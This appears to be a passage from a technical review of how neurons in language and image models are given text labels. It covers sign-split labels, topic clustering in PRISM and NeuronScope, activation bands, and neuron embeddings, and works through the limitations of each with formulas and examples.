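The average label score falls from layer 1 to layer 11 and then rises again. In layers 14 to 18 and in layers 30 and 31, the scores form two peaks, with one group of labels clearly better than the other. Choi and colleagues report the peaks without explaining them. Some neurons may be easier to describe than others. But the team averaged its results over both polarities, so the peaks could also come from neurons with one side that is easy to describe and one that is hard. One could distinguish these explanations by plotting each neuron's two scores against each other. The published averages also don't show whether negative sides get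 worse labels than positive ones.

### Are the two labels related?

Transluce's "West/East coast" example suggests that they can be. The most negative exemplars mention a trip to Portland in the Pacific Northwest, new homes in Kent, Washington, the salmon fisheries of Puget Sound and a view over the Strait of Juan de Fuca. The most positive ones mention backcountry skiing in the eastern Sierra, beers "from the east coast", and a date with the time offset −0500, which is US Eastern Standard Time.

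The two sides seem to contrast within a shared context, American geography, but the neuron's name doesn't fit them exactly. The negative exemplars all come from one corner of the West Coast, and the positive ones include the eastern Sierra, which is in California. "The Pacific Northwest" and "east or eastern, in an American setting" might describe the sides better. Seven excerpts are too few to be sure, and nobody has reported checking whether American places are also absent when the neuron's gate is closed, which would settle the question.

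Choi and colleagues say that the two sides are "often related" and that they found several interesting pairs, but they don't give a count. The later papers that use Transluce's labels don't include one either.

One could make a rough estimate from the database by turning every label into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and measuring how close each neuron's two labels are. Pairs of labels from different neurons in the same layer would provide a baseline, which is needed because vague labels resemble each other whatever the neurons do. Transluce already embeds labels to group neurons with similar descriptions, according to *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026), a study of ethical reasoning that relies on the database. High similarity could mean that a neuron's two sides form a contrast, such as west and east, or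 that they do much the same thing.

### What the scores miss

Transluce scores each label on the strongest exemplars from its own side and five random texts, but never on the strongest exemplars from the other side. Suppose both sides of the coast neuron had the label "places on the coasts of the United States". On the positive side, the label would correctly predict activity in texts about the east coast. It would also wrongly predict activity in texts about Puget Sound, but five random texts are unlikely to include one. The same problem would occur in reverse on the negative side. Both labels could therefore score well without distinguishing the two sides, and only scoring them together would reveal this.

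Sometimes an exemplar provides the missing test by accident. The excerpt about beer mentions brews from the east coast and then from the west. If the activation is high at "east" and low at "west", a label that covers both coasts will lose some correlation there. The simulator still can't predict that "west" makes the neuron's activation negative, because its scale starts at 0.

The score doesn't show whether a neuron is lopsided either. Correlation doesn't depend on scale, so a negative side that never goes below −2 can score as well as a positive side that reaches 14.

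When one side of a neuron has several meanings, they have to share one label. *NeuronScope* (2026) argues that a single description leads to "vague generalizations" and proposes a pipeline with several labels per neuron. Best-of-*k* should remove the vaguest descriptions, but the winner may be a precise label for only part of what the side does. Choi and colleagues saw signs of this when they used the database, where some neurons with "bible" in their labels were active on texts unrelated to the Bible. They suggest superposition as a possible cause. Users who wanted to change the model's behaviour also needed to know when a neuron would *not* respond, and Choi and colleagues concluded that they needed a score based on precision.

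Weaker activations get no description, yet the activations that influence a particular answer are often not the extreme ones. Choi and colleagues noticed that neurons with a large effect on the model's output sometimes had activations well below those of the exemplars, on kinds of text that the labels might not cover.

*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) provides an independent test. Its method, ROTATE, turns a neuron's weight vector until it lines up with a small set of vocabulary tokens, then sets those tokens aside and repeats the search, which yields dozens of directions per vector. A language model describes each direction, and another merges the descriptions into one label for the neuron's positive activations and one for its negative activations. ROTATE therefore keeps the polarity split but draws on much more than the top exemplars.

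A judge, Gemini 3 Flash, compared ROTATE's labels with Transluce's on 150 random neurons from layers 12, 18 and 22 of the same Llama model. It read a text that activated the neuron and chose the label that explained it better. It made each choice twice, with the order of the labels swapped, and a split decision counted as a tie. ROTATE won most comparisons. Its lead was largest on texts ranked 100 to 500 by activation, where it won 63–69% of the time.

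We would expect that pattern if Transluce's labels described the neuron's strongest activations and little else. However, the comparison probably favors ROTATE. The judge sees only texts that activate the neuron, so a label that lists many things has an advantage and isn't penalized for including things that don't activate it. A label merged from dozens of descriptions is likely to benefit from this. The test shows that Transluce's labels miss some of what activates the neuron, but it doesn't show that ROTATE's are more precise.

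### The split since 2024

Transluce doesn't appear to have published labels for the neurons of a second model. In mid-2026, its page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data, listed 14 models and no public datasets. The models included the Llama explainer and simulator from October 2024. Several newer ones, from December 2025 and January 2026, have names that begin with "features_explain" and are all for versions of Llama.

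Transluce still uses the 2024 labels and the split. Its paper *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies circuits, the sets of components behind a particular answer, and includes a sign in every neuron's name. For example, L23/N8079− is the negative side of neuron 8079 in layer 23, and its label concerns the word "is" in statements about state capitals.

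*ADAG*, a follow-up by Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), labels groups of neurons and departs from the split by giving each group one label for the input tokens that drive it and another for its effect on the next word. It reuses the 2024 explainer and simulator for the first label. The scores for the effect on the next word run from −10 to 10, so the second label has to account for both the words that the group promotes and those that it suppresses. A label that doesn't distinguish the two will score poorly, and the 2024 labels were never tested for this.

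*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026), a paper from outside Transluce, uses Transluce's circuit code on Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. It describes each neuron's positive and negative behaviour separately and shows only the description that matches the neuron's sign on the prompt. This is sensible because a neuron has only one sign at each token.

Even when the sign matches, the label may not fit, because the neuron may be responding weakly or to a second meaning on the same side that the label leaves out. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* sorts neurons by the database's labels to work out how the model handles moral questions, but acknowledges that it did not verify the individual labels on those prompts.

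## How are a neuron's examples grouped by topic and each group labelled?

Splitting a neuron by sign doesn't help when both of its meanings have the same sign. If weekdays and kitchen tools both make a neuron strongly positive, the two kinds of text end up in one list of exemplars, and a pipeline has to sort that list before it can write two good labels. PRISM and NeuronScope do this for language models. PRISM sorts the texts and then labels each group, while NeuronScope first has a language model write down what the texts seem to have in common and then sorts those statements.

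### Earlier work on image models

Researchers who study image classifiers encountered this problem first. One way to explain a neuron is to synthesise an image that activates it as strongly as possible, but the result tends to blend everything the neuron responds to. In 2016, Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune proposed multifaceted feature visualization, which groups the training images that activate a neuron most and synthesises one image per group. For a neuron that responds to grocery stores, the method produces separate images of storefronts and rows of produce. Because it groups images by appearance, it separates these two aspects of one concept just as it would separate unrelated concepts such as cats and cars.

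In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (2020), Jesse Mu and Jacob Andreas gave each neuron one label, which could be a logical formula with "and", "or" and "not". They searched for the formula whose matching image regions overlapped best with the regions where the neuron was active. If A and B are unrelated, the formula "A or B" amounts to two labels. Describe-and-Dissect, a later method in which language models write the labels for image neurons, can give one neuron several labels. It merges two labels when the cosine similarity of their embeddings is above 0.81.

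### PRISM: sort the texts, then label each group

PRISM, the pipeline in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, has five steps.

1. Run the model on 512-token excerpts from C4, a cleaned crawl of the web, and average the neuron's activation over each excerpt.
2. Take the excerpts whose averages are in the top 1%, divide that range into 1,000 narrow percentile bins, and keep one excerpt from each.
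3. Use a sentence encoder to turn each of the 1,000 excerpts into an embedding.
4. Sort the embeddings into five groups with *k*-means.
5. From each group, take the 20 excerpts with the highest averages, put square brackets around their most active tokens, and ask Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro for a short label.

The *k*-means algorithm starts with *k* provisional centres, assigns each excerpt to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its excerpts, and repeats until nothing changes. It is looking for groups $C_1,\dots,C_k$ that make the sum

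$$\sum_{j=1}^{k}\;\sum_{x\in C_j}\lVert e(x)-\mu_j\rVert^2$$

as small as it can, where $e(x)$ is the embedding of excerpt $x$ and $\mu_j$ is the centre of group $j$. The neuron's activations don't appear in this sum. They determine which excerpts enter the sample, but after that the groups depend only on what the encoder represents.

Step 2 helps find topics that an ordinary exemplar list can miss. Suppose the top 20 excerpts for our neuron are all about weekdays, but a third of those in its top 1% are about kitchen tools. A pipeline that uses only the top 20 would miss the kitchen tools, while PRISM's sample would contain over 300 excerpts about them, enough to form a group. Step 5 then selects the strongest excerpts within each group, so Gemini reads at most 100 of the 1,000 excerpts. The rest only help determine the boundaries between groups.

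A drawback of averaging over the excerpt is that PRISM favours texts that keep the neuron moderately active over texts that activate it strongly on a single token. A neuron that reaches 10 on one token and 0 on the other 511 has an average of about 0.02, while one that stays at 0.5 throughout has an average of 0.5. PRISM also brackets every token above the 90th percentile of activation within the excerpt, which is about 51 tokens in a full-length excerpt, even if the neuron responds to only a few. Gemini also receives the activation values of the bracketed tokens, which it can use to distinguish strong activations from weak ones.

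Texts shorter than 512 tokens need padding, and the padding may have led to at least one label. For neuron 6472 in layer 30 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, PRISM produced a label about end-of-sequence tokens that follow descriptions of services, products or academic programs. Web pages don't normally contain these tokens, but many pipelines use them as padding. The neuron may well respond to them, but that would be little evidence of how it behaves on ordinary text.

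PRISM takes about nine minutes per neuron on one A100 GPU. At that rate, Llama's 458,752 neurons would take almost eight years on a single GPU, though the actual time should be shorter because one pass over the corpus can supply excerpts for many neurons. The team labelled 60 randomly chosen units in each of four settings, two with neurons and two with sparse autoencoder features. The explainer was Gemini 1.5 Pro, now an old model, but the open model Qwen3 32B did about as well in that role.

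### A neuron with five groups

The paper's main example is neuron 3815 in the last layer of GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI had listed as "possibly monosemantic". PRISM produced five labels for it, and the paper highlights three from groups with fairly different average activations.

| Label, shortened | Average activation in the group |
|---|---|
| Quantities, especially numbers, and periods of time | 0.46 |
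| Personal experiences or opinions | 0.42 |
| "A" or "an" before nouns for events, times, groups, places and objects | 0.75 |

The first two labels describe subject matter, and the third describes a piece of grammar. The labels could be three meanings, as the paper proposes, or the neuron could respond to indefinite articles everywhere. The second case might produce the same three labels because "a" and "an" are common in talk of quantities and times ("a week", "a few") and in personal stories ("a great experience"). Comparing the bracketed tokens would help to tell these cases apart, since the topics are incidental if "a" and "an" dominate the brackets in all the groups.

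### What a sentence encoder can't see

The same problem can arise with other neurons, because a sentence encoder mainly represents what a text is about and doesn't record which tokens activated the neuron. Many neurons respond to a particular token, spelling or grammatical construction that occurs in texts on every subject, but their exemplars will still fall into groups by subject.

PRISM, for example, gave several labels to one feature of GPT-2 Small. The feature comes from a sparse autoencoder, but the pipeline treats it exactly as it treats a neuron. One label mentions financial institutions, people's names and medical scans. Another mentions International Business Machines and cystic fibrosis. A third describes a person's name containing "ib". Those two letters probably explain at least the second label too, since both "IBM" and "fibrosis" contain them. A reader who saw only the first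 two labels would think the feature was thoroughly polysemantic.

The explainer's instructions make this more likely. It must not list the highlighted words or quote any words from the texts, and must look for overarching concepts instead. This prevents it from just copying the bracketed text, but that text would have been the best label for a neuron that responds to one word or a few letters.

The opposite error, where two meanings end up in one group, can also happen. Suppose some posts in a collection of food blogs activate our neuron with "Sunday" and others with "saucepan". Because the posts are all about cooking, the encoder will place them close together, and *k*-means will probably put them in the same group. The label for that group then again has to cover two meanings in one phrase. Since *k*-means assigns each excerpt to exactly one group, a post that contains both words also can't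 count towards both meanings, which is a real limitation with excerpts of several hundred words.

The choice of encoder also matters. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025) clusters the image patches that most activate a neuron in a vision model, and scores how far apart the clusters are in meaning. When the score was computed with a different text encoder, the new ranking of 200 neurons had a rank correlation of only about 0.21 with the original. The experiment used images, and it changed only how the clusters were scored, not how they were formed. Still, since the scores depended so much on the encoder, we shouldn't expect two encoders to divide a neuron's texts in the same way.

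### NeuronScope: label first, then sort the statements

*NeuronScope* (January 2026) draws its exemplars from the same two sources as Transluce. It then processes them in the following steps, without embedding them.

1. GPT-4o reads strongly activating texts and writes long raw labels that mention every pattern it notices.
2. GPT-4o splits the raw labels into single conditions. Each is a full sentence beginning with words such as "This neuron activates when".
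3. An OpenAI embedding model converts each condition into an embedding.
4. A clustering algorithm called HDBSCAN sorts the embeddings into groups of two or more, and the condition nearest the centre of each group becomes that group's draft label.
5. GPT-4o revises each draft for up to five rounds. In every round it reads the earlier versions with their simulation scores and writes eight new candidates, and the pipeline keeps the best.

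Unlike *k*-means, HDBSCAN does not require choosing the number of groups in advance. It looks for regions where points lie close together and keeps the groups that persist over a wide range of distances. It leaves points outside these regions ungrouped, as noise. With a minimum group size of 2, two similar statements are enough to form a group, but a statement that resembles no other will usually be left out.

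The last step runs a form of best-of-*k* with feedback separately for each group and can try 40 candidates per label. The pipeline stops at the fifth round because the gains had become small by about then in a sample of 20 neurons.

Grouping statements has an advantage over grouping texts, because a statement can be about a particular token. If a neuron responds to symbols in computer code, all its exemplars may look alike to a sentence encoder because they are all code. But "activates on the plus sign" and "activates at the start of a comment" are different sentences, so they have a fair chance of ending up in different groups.

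The drawback is that the explainer again has to find all the meanings in one undivided set of exemplars. If GPT-4o describes only the weekdays and misses the kitchen tools, sorting afterwards will not recover them. PRISM's explainer has an easier task because it reads each group separately.

### From three raw labels to six final ones

*NeuronScope* traces neuron 8893 in layer 5 of Llama-3.1-8B through every stage of labelling. GPT-4o's first raw label describes mentions of calculation, with words like "Calculate" and "Compute". The second describes the beginnings of lines of code or comments, and the third describes incomplete or faulty code, with symbols like "#" or oddly placed double curly brackets. The paper then lists 16 single conditions, six draft labels and the six final labels refined from those drafts. The table compares the final labels with the raw labels and the single conditions.

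| Final label, shortened | In the three raw labels? | In the 16 conditions? |
|---|---|---|
| "#" on its own, or oddly placed or empty double curly brackets | Yes, in the third | "#" has a condition; the empty brackets don't |
| "+" marking added lines in a record of code changes | No | Only "+" as a symbol that joins things in code |
| "#" at the start of a comment in Python | Only "#" in general | Nearly; one condition has "#" in comments |
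| Code with errors | Yes, in the third | No |
| Unfinished code | Yes, in the third | No |
| First character of a new comment line | Yes, in the second | Yes |
| *No final label* | Calculation, in the first | Yes, in two conditions |

Each draft label should be one of the conditions, but only one of the six drafts appears among the 16 listed. The paper most likely prints a selection from longer lists, although it calls the example complete. These possible omissions make it hard to say why calculation, the pattern GPT-4o described first, has no final label. HDBSCAN may have treated the two statements about it as noise, or they may have formed a group that the paper didn't print.

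The six remaining labels overlap. Three concern "#" or the start of a comment. Two concern broken code, and both seem to come from a single sentence in which GPT-4o speculated that the neuron responds to code in need of attention. The other concerns the plus sign. A reasonable summary of all six might be "comment markers and plus signs in code, and perhaps code with something missing".

### How a guess becomes a group

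The double curly brackets in the first final label probably have nothing to do with the neuron. Choi and colleagues put these brackets around active tokens in their explainer's prompts, and Arora and colleagues later kept the convention. *NeuronScope*'s raw labels for other neurons quote exemplars with words in the same brackets, such as "{{Select}}-Object", so its explainer's prompts almost certainly contained them too. GPT-4o appears to have treated the highlighting as part of the code. This error passed from a raw label into a condition and then a draft label, and refinement didn't remove it. Transluce's best-of-25 discarded a candidate with a similar mistake, but NeuronScope keeps one label for every group, so even a group based on a mistake gets a label.

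A pattern can also easily gain weight through wording alone. The second raw label for neuron 8893 is two sentences long, and the decomposition step turned it into seven conditions, one for each item in GPT-4o's lists. All seven end in "in programming snippets". HDBSCAN therefore receives seven points close together, which look like strong evidence for a group, but they all come from one GPT-4o answer and don't reflect how often the neuron fires at the start of a line. In PRISM, by contrast, a large group at least corresponds to a large number of texts. The standard opening of every condition may also make groups harder to tell apart, since sentences that begin with the same words tend to have more similar embeddings.

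Clusters of statements can also differ in generality without differing in meaning. For neuron 12085 in layer 5, Transluce's method produced a single label, which describes American university towns such as Corvallis, Fort Collins and Rolla. NeuronScope produced three labels: only the word "Rolla", towns known for an institution or event, and any populated place in the world. Every text that fits the first label also fits the third, so these look like narrow, middling and broad guesses at one meaning.

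Refinement can't repair a bad grouping, because it happens after the grouping and never merges or splits groups. It might even make the labels more alike. According to the paper's formulas, the pipeline scores each label on the texts that belong to its own meaning, but none of the steps assigns these texts to groups, and the appendix defines the score on held-out texts in general. If the pipeline tests all of a neuron's labels on the same texts, an accurate label for a rare meaning will predict few of the activations, and GPT-4o can raise that label's score by rewriting it to cover the common meaning.

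### How many groups?

Using a fixed number of groups is simple and makes neurons easy to compare, but the number may not match how many meanings a neuron has. For one sparse autoencoder feature in the small model Gemma 2, PRISM wrote five labels that all concern time and differ only in context. This repetition does little harm if readers see all five labels together and notice it. Having too few groups is more serious, for example when a neuron has eight meanings, and the paper acknowledges that five groups may miss some meanings, including important ones.

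The sum that *k*-means minimises can't determine how many groups to use, because it keeps falling as $k$ grows and reaches zero when every excerpt has its own group. The PRISM team tried different values and found that with more groups, the best label for each neuron improved but the average label got worse, because coherent patterns were split across several groups. They chose five as a compromise between detail and readability.

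Even with a generous $k$, a rare meaning may not get its own group. Suppose that a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the $N$ excerpts carry a second meaning, and that their centre lies at a distance $D$ from the centre of the others. Separating them lowers the sum by $N\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)D^2$. The alternative is to cut the larger group in two along its widest direction. If the excerpts are normally distributed in that direction with standard deviation $s$, the cut lowers the sum by about $N(1-\varepsilon)\cdot\tfrac{2}{\pi}s^2$. Separating the second meaning is the better move only if

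$$D > s\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi\varepsilon}} \approx \frac{0.8\,s}{\sqrt{\varepsilon}} .$$

$D$ has to be about 1.5 times $s$ for a meaning that accounts for 30% of the excerpts, and 5.6 times $s$ for one that accounts for 2%. So PRISM could easily use all five of its groups for weekdays, in sports reports, school notices, event listings, office memos and court records, and scatter 20 excerpts about kitchen tools among them, even though 20 would be enough to write a label from.

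HDBSCAN is better suited to small, tight groups, and it lets the number of groups vary from one neuron to the next. In the four layers of each model that *NeuronScope* studied, the average was between 4.5 and 5.5 groups per neuron for Llama-3.1-8B, but only 2.2 to 2.5 for Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. The algorithm counts clusters of GPT-4o's sentences, so a model whose exemplars lead GPT-4o to write longer answers will get higher numbers, whether or not its neurons have more meanings. The paper doesn't investigate the reason for the gap between models. The neurons also aren't typical, because *NeuronScope* picked the 200 in each layer that activated most often, and a neuron that is active on many texts has more opportunity to respond to different things.

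The settings also affect the number of groups. HDBSCAN's standard software package doesn't put everything into one group unless the user turns that option on, and *NeuronScope* doesn't mention doing so. With the default, a neuron whose statements all agree gets either no groups or at least two. The averages for Gemma and Qwen are barely above two, so many of those neurons may have received the smallest number of labels the algorithm could give. Choosing a minimum group size of 2 instead of, say, 5 also affects the number of groups, much as choosing $k$ does, but less visibly.

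Describe-and-Dissect's rule suggests a third approach: write more labels than needed, then merge those that mean nearly the same thing. Applied to PRISM, this would reduce the five labels about time to one or two, so one could start with ten or twenty groups with little risk of repetition. The similarity threshold would need to be set separately for each embedding model, because a cosine similarity of 0.81 can mean that two labels are nearly identical in one model and only vaguely similar in another. This approach also wouldn't merge the labels about IBM and cystic fibrosis, because their wording has nothing in common, even if the neuron responds to both for the same reason.

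### Splitting by both sign and group

PRISM considers only positive activations when it highlights tokens for the explainer, and it selects excerpts with high average activations. This is reasonable for GPT-2 XL, where negative activations are negligible. But PRISM also labels neurons in Llama, which has gated MLPs, and there it ignores all the negative activations. The averaging in step 1 makes this worse because activations of opposite sign cancel. If a neuron reaches 8 at three tokens and −8 at three others, the excerpt averages zero, the same as one on which the neuron is inactive. NeuronScope likewise defines its exemplars as texts with large activation values, though all three of its models are gated.

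The pipelines that account for sign don't also group by topic. Transluce and ROTATE both end with one label per sign, although ROTATE has dozens of descriptions before it merges them. The tool from Gerstner and Schütze separates the sign combinations but doesn't label the texts or sort them by topic. No published pipeline seems to produce labels split by sign and then by group.

Combining the two methods would not be technically difficult. One could rank excerpts by their highest and lowest single activations, as Choi and colleagues do, which avoids the cancelling, and then run PRISM's last three steps on each list. Five groups per side would give ten labels per neuron, or about 4.6 million for Llama-3.1-8B. Neurons that activate strongly in only one direction would need care, because *k*-means would still divide the weak side's texts into five groups. A sensible pipeline would group a side's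 texts only if their activations reach a minimum strength, and would print the activations next to the labels.

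## Can the examples be grouped by activation level or by cause instead?

A pipeline that sorts exemplars by topic ignores how strongly each text activates the neuron and which part of the text is responsible. Exemplars could instead be grouped by activation level, so that each group contains texts that activate the neuron about equally strongly, or by cause, so that each group contains texts for which the same upstream parts of the model made the neuron fire.

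### Dividing the scale into bands

Splitting by sign is the simplest way to group examples by activation level, with a single boundary at zero. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) used more boundaries on neurons in image classifiers. They built on the method of Mu and Andreas, which searches for the logical formula that best fits a neuron's highest activations, usually the top 0.5%. La Rosa and colleagues used *k*-means to group all of a neuron's non-zero activations by value into five bands, then searched for a separate formula for each band.

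The best formula $L$ for a band is the one with the highest overlap score,

$$\mathrm{IoU}(L) = \frac{\sum_x |M(x)\cap S(x,L)|}{\sum_x |M(x)\cup S(x,L)|} ,$$

where $M(x)$ is the part of image $x$ in which the activation falls within the band, and $S(x,L)$ is the part whose annotations satisfy the formula. Each formula combines three concepts. The original search took about an hour per neuron, but a shortcut that estimates the overlap in advance reduced this to under two minutes.

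Many of the resulting labels for weak activations are meaningless combinations of colours, such as "black or blue or grey", and the same few recur across neurons. When La Rosa and colleagues ran the method on untrained networks, every band received labels of this kind, so the search seems to default to them when activations are effectively random. The researchers call bands with these labels unspecialised.

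| Band, lowest to highest | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unspecialised, ResNet18 (no negative activations) | 93% | 37% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Unspecialised, DenseNet161 (both signs) | 5% | 60% | 95% | 30% | 5% |
| Average overlap score, ResNet18 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

In both networks, the meaningless labels are concentrated near zero activation. In DenseNet161, the most negative band is specialised as often as the most positive one, which gives some support for labelling negative activations separately. The last row shows that the least meaningful labels score highest, so high scores can be misleading. Weak activations and common colours both cover large parts of many images, so they overlap a lot whether or not the neuron responds to colour.

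Above the unspecialised bands, a neuron's labels can describe the same concept in different contexts or different concepts altogether. Neuron 455 responds to streets in all of these bands, but in more specific contexts as the activation rises. For neuron 368, the labels of different bands include windmills, closets and amusement parks. One good label would tell us almost as much about neuron 455 as a separate label for each band, but a label from only the top band of neuron 368 would leave out much of what it responds to.

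La Rosa and colleagues inspected 128 neurons by hand and judged about 85% of them polysemantic over the full range of activations, though they warn that these judgements are subjective. Mu and Andreas had found 31% polysemantic at the highest activations. Comparing the two figures isn't quite fair, because five formulas of three concepts contain 105 pairs of concepts that might seem unrelated, while one formula contains three pairs.

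Work on language models has approached ranges from the other direction, by starting with known classes of text and asking where on a neuron's scale each class falls. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, used datasets such as AG-News, whose articles are already sorted into world, sports, business, and science and technology. For each neuron and class $c$, they computed the mean $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$ of the activations and assigned the class the range

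$$[\,\mu_c - 2.5\,\sigma_c,\;\; \mu_c + 2.5\,\sigma_c\,] .$$

This suits values that are normally distributed within a class, as they roughly were in Llama-3.2-3B. Haider and colleagues also report that different classes overlap little in the neurons with the highest activations, and more in the others. They use the ranges mainly to change a neuron's activation only when it falls in a chosen class's range.

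The ranges can overlap a lot even when the averages clearly differ. If two classes have the same standard deviation, their ranges are separate only when the means are more than five standard deviations apart. When the means are three standard deviations apart, 31% of one class falls in the other's range, and when they are two apart, 69% does. Text with an activation in the business range therefore isn't necessarily about business.

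Some of the examples seem to change gradually rather than fall into distinct bands. Neuron 1525, for example, has a range for science and technology. Articles near the middle of that range are about microchips. Those near the top lean towards business, such as one about flat-rate Wi-Fi subscriptions, and those near the bottom include one about a genetic change that produced marathon racers.

These neurons are also coordinates of the hidden state passed between layers, not MLP neurons. Each is a sum of many contributions, so it isn't surprising that their activations look normally distributed. An activation in a gated MLP is a product of two readings. Even if both readings were independent and normally distributed around zero, and the gate left its reading unchanged, the product would have a kurtosis (a measure of how heavy the tails are) of 9, compared with 3 for a normal distribution. A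 range of 2.5 standard deviations around the mean would then cover the sharp peak at zero and leave out many of the strong activations that most need labels.

### How far down the scale do labels work?

*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* tested this on MLP neurons in GPT-2 XL. It ranked the excerpts by average activation, split them into quarters, and ran its usual pipeline on each quarter, sorting the excerpts by topic and writing five labels. It scored labels by AUC, the probability that a text written to fit the label activates the neuron more than a random control text does. The last two rows of the table are controls from a separate experiment.

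| Source of the labels | AUC, best of five labels | AUC, average of five |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% (PRISM's usual setting) | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Top quarter | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Upper middle quarter | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| Lower middle quarter | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| Bottom quarter | 0.69 | 0.53 |
| Random texts in random groups | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Labels taken from other neurons | 0.65 | 0.52 |

The bottom quarter scores no better than random texts. The middle quarters score slightly higher, but their confidence intervals overlap those of the controls. The PRISM team concludes that stronger activations give better labels.

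Part of the drop comes from the test itself. A perfect label for the bottom quarter would describe texts that activate the neuron *less* than most control texts do. If the texts written from a label had activations spread evenly between the percentiles $q_1$ and $q_2$ of the control texts, its AUC would be

$$\frac{q_1+q_2}{2} ,$$

which is 0.125 for the bottom quarter, 0.375 and 0.625 for the middle ones, and 0.875 for the top. So a low score in the lower quarters doesn't by itself mean that a label is bad. The actual averages of 0.53 to 0.56 suggest that the labels below the top quarter mostly described ordinary text, with little connection to how strongly the neuron responded. That would make sense in GPT-2 XL, whose neurons are close to zero on most texts.

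The result for the top quarter matters more for existing pipelines. Labels drawn from the top 1% score no better than labels drawn from the top 25%, so this test gives no reason to restrict exemplars to the top 1%. It is weaker evidence that the whole top quarter can be described equally well, because the explainer still reads only the 20 strongest excerpts in each topic group. The AUC also doesn't measure whether the wider range added any meanings.

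Labels based only on a neuron's highest activations are therefore best read as descriptions of its strongest responses. Moderately strong activations may need their own labels, as the image results suggest, and activations near zero may have no pattern to describe.

### Reading a text the way the neuron reads it

Grouping by cause requires a record of what drove each activation. Foote (2024), in *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings*, gets one from the first step of the neuron's own arithmetic. A standard MLP neuron multiplies each entry of the residual stream $h$ by the matching entry of its weight vector $w$ and adds up the products. Foote keeps the products separate and calls the resulting vector a neuron embedding:

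$$e = h \odot w, \qquad a = \sigma\Big(\sum_i e_i + b\Big).$$

Here $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. Parts of the residual stream that have little effect on the neuron have weights near zero, so they nearly disappear from the embedding, however prominent they are in the text. Foote takes the embedding only at the token where the neuron fires most strongly, and a sentence encoder can't single out that token.

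Foote ran 10,000 web texts through GPT-2 Small. For each neuron, he kept up to 100 examples that reached at least 75% of its known maximum activation, taking the first to pass that threshold rather than the strongest to get more variety. He then merged examples step by step, starting with the most similar, until the clusters were more than 0.5 apart in cosine distance (one minus the cosine similarity). The merging produces a tree in which related clusters sit on neighbouring branches. A neuron in layer 7 had six clusters, two of which concerned numbers of events.

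In another neuron, one behaviour outnumbered a second by almost 50 to 1. If we drew 20 of its examples at random, the chance of missing the rarer behaviour would be

$$\left(\tfrac{50}{51}\right)^{20} \approx 0.67 ,$$

so an explainer that reads 20 exemplars would usually see no sign of it. With at most 100 examples per neuron, the rare cluster can contain only about two texts. They show where to look, but more examples would be needed for a reliable label.

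Weighting by $w$ makes the clusters tighter. Over all neurons, the median distance within clusters fell from 0.31 with the unweighted residual stream to 0.21 with the weighted one, and the distance between clusters rose from 0.63 to 0.73. Nobody checked on a large scale whether the tighter clusters match meanings better; Foote reports only an informal impression that they contain fewer errors.

The products also depend on the coordinates used for the residual stream. Rotating $h$ and $w$ together leaves $w\cdot h$, and hence the activation, unchanged, but it changes the individual products and may change the clusters.

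### The word "bank" in two kinds of text

A constructed example shows how grouping by cause can differ from grouping by topic. Suppose the residual stream has three entries, one each for the word "bank", a financial context and a river context. At "bank" in a text about loans it is $(3,4,0)$, and at "bank" in a text about fishing it is $(3,0,4)$. Two neurons take these vectors as input, with different weights and no bias.

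| | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | (2, 0.1, 0.1) | (0, 1.6, 1.6) |
| Embedding of the loan text | (6, 0.4, 0) | (0, 6.4, 0) |
| Embedding of the fishing text | (6, 0, 0.4) | (0, 0, 6.4) |
| Sum for each text | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Cosine distance between the embeddings | 0.004 | 1 |
| Groups by topic | 2 | 2 |
| Groups by activation level | 1 | 1 |
| Groups by cause | 1 | 2 |

Neuron A responds to the word *bank*, almost regardless of the surrounding topic. Grouping its examples by topic would give it two labels, perhaps "lending and finance" and "rivers and shorelines", although the single label "the word *bank*" would be better. Neuron B responds to two unrelated things that both occur in texts containing *bank*. The two neurons have identical activations on these texts, so neither topic nor activation level can distinguish them.

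More exemplars would help, since B would also fire on texts about mortgages or ferries that never mention a bank. An explainer might then detect that only A's groups share a word. But PRISM's explainer receives each group separately and may not quote words from the texts, so it is unlikely to detect this.

Grouping by cause can also split a single meaning. A neuron might fire on "Monday" because of the word itself, and on "the day after Sunday" because attention heads combined information from earlier tokens. Most people would say these two causes share one meaning. Grouping by cause is a good way to detect a shared trigger behind different topics, but finding a second cause isn't enough to show that the neuron has a second meaning.

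### Tracing the cause further back

Foote's embedding is a special case of a general way to attribute an activation to its inputs, called gradient × activation. Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, apply it to image classifiers. If $A_i$ is the activation of unit $i$ in the layer below and $A_k$ is that of the neuron under study, the attribution is

$$R_i = A_i\,\frac{\partial A_k}{\partial A_i} ,$$

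which is large when unit $i$ is active and a small change in it would noticeably change the neuron. For a standard MLP neuron that reads $h$, this gives $h_i w_i$ times a number that is the same for every $i$. Cosine distance ignores such a number when it is positive, as it is for strong activations, so the clusters would be the same as Foote's.

The general formula also covers gated neurons, for which a single weight vector isn't enough. With a strongly positive gate reading $g$ and an up reading $u$, the attribution is approximately

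$$R_i \approx h_i\,(u\,w_{g,i} + g\,w_{u,i}) .$$

Nobody seems to have published clusters of this kind for a gated language model's neurons.

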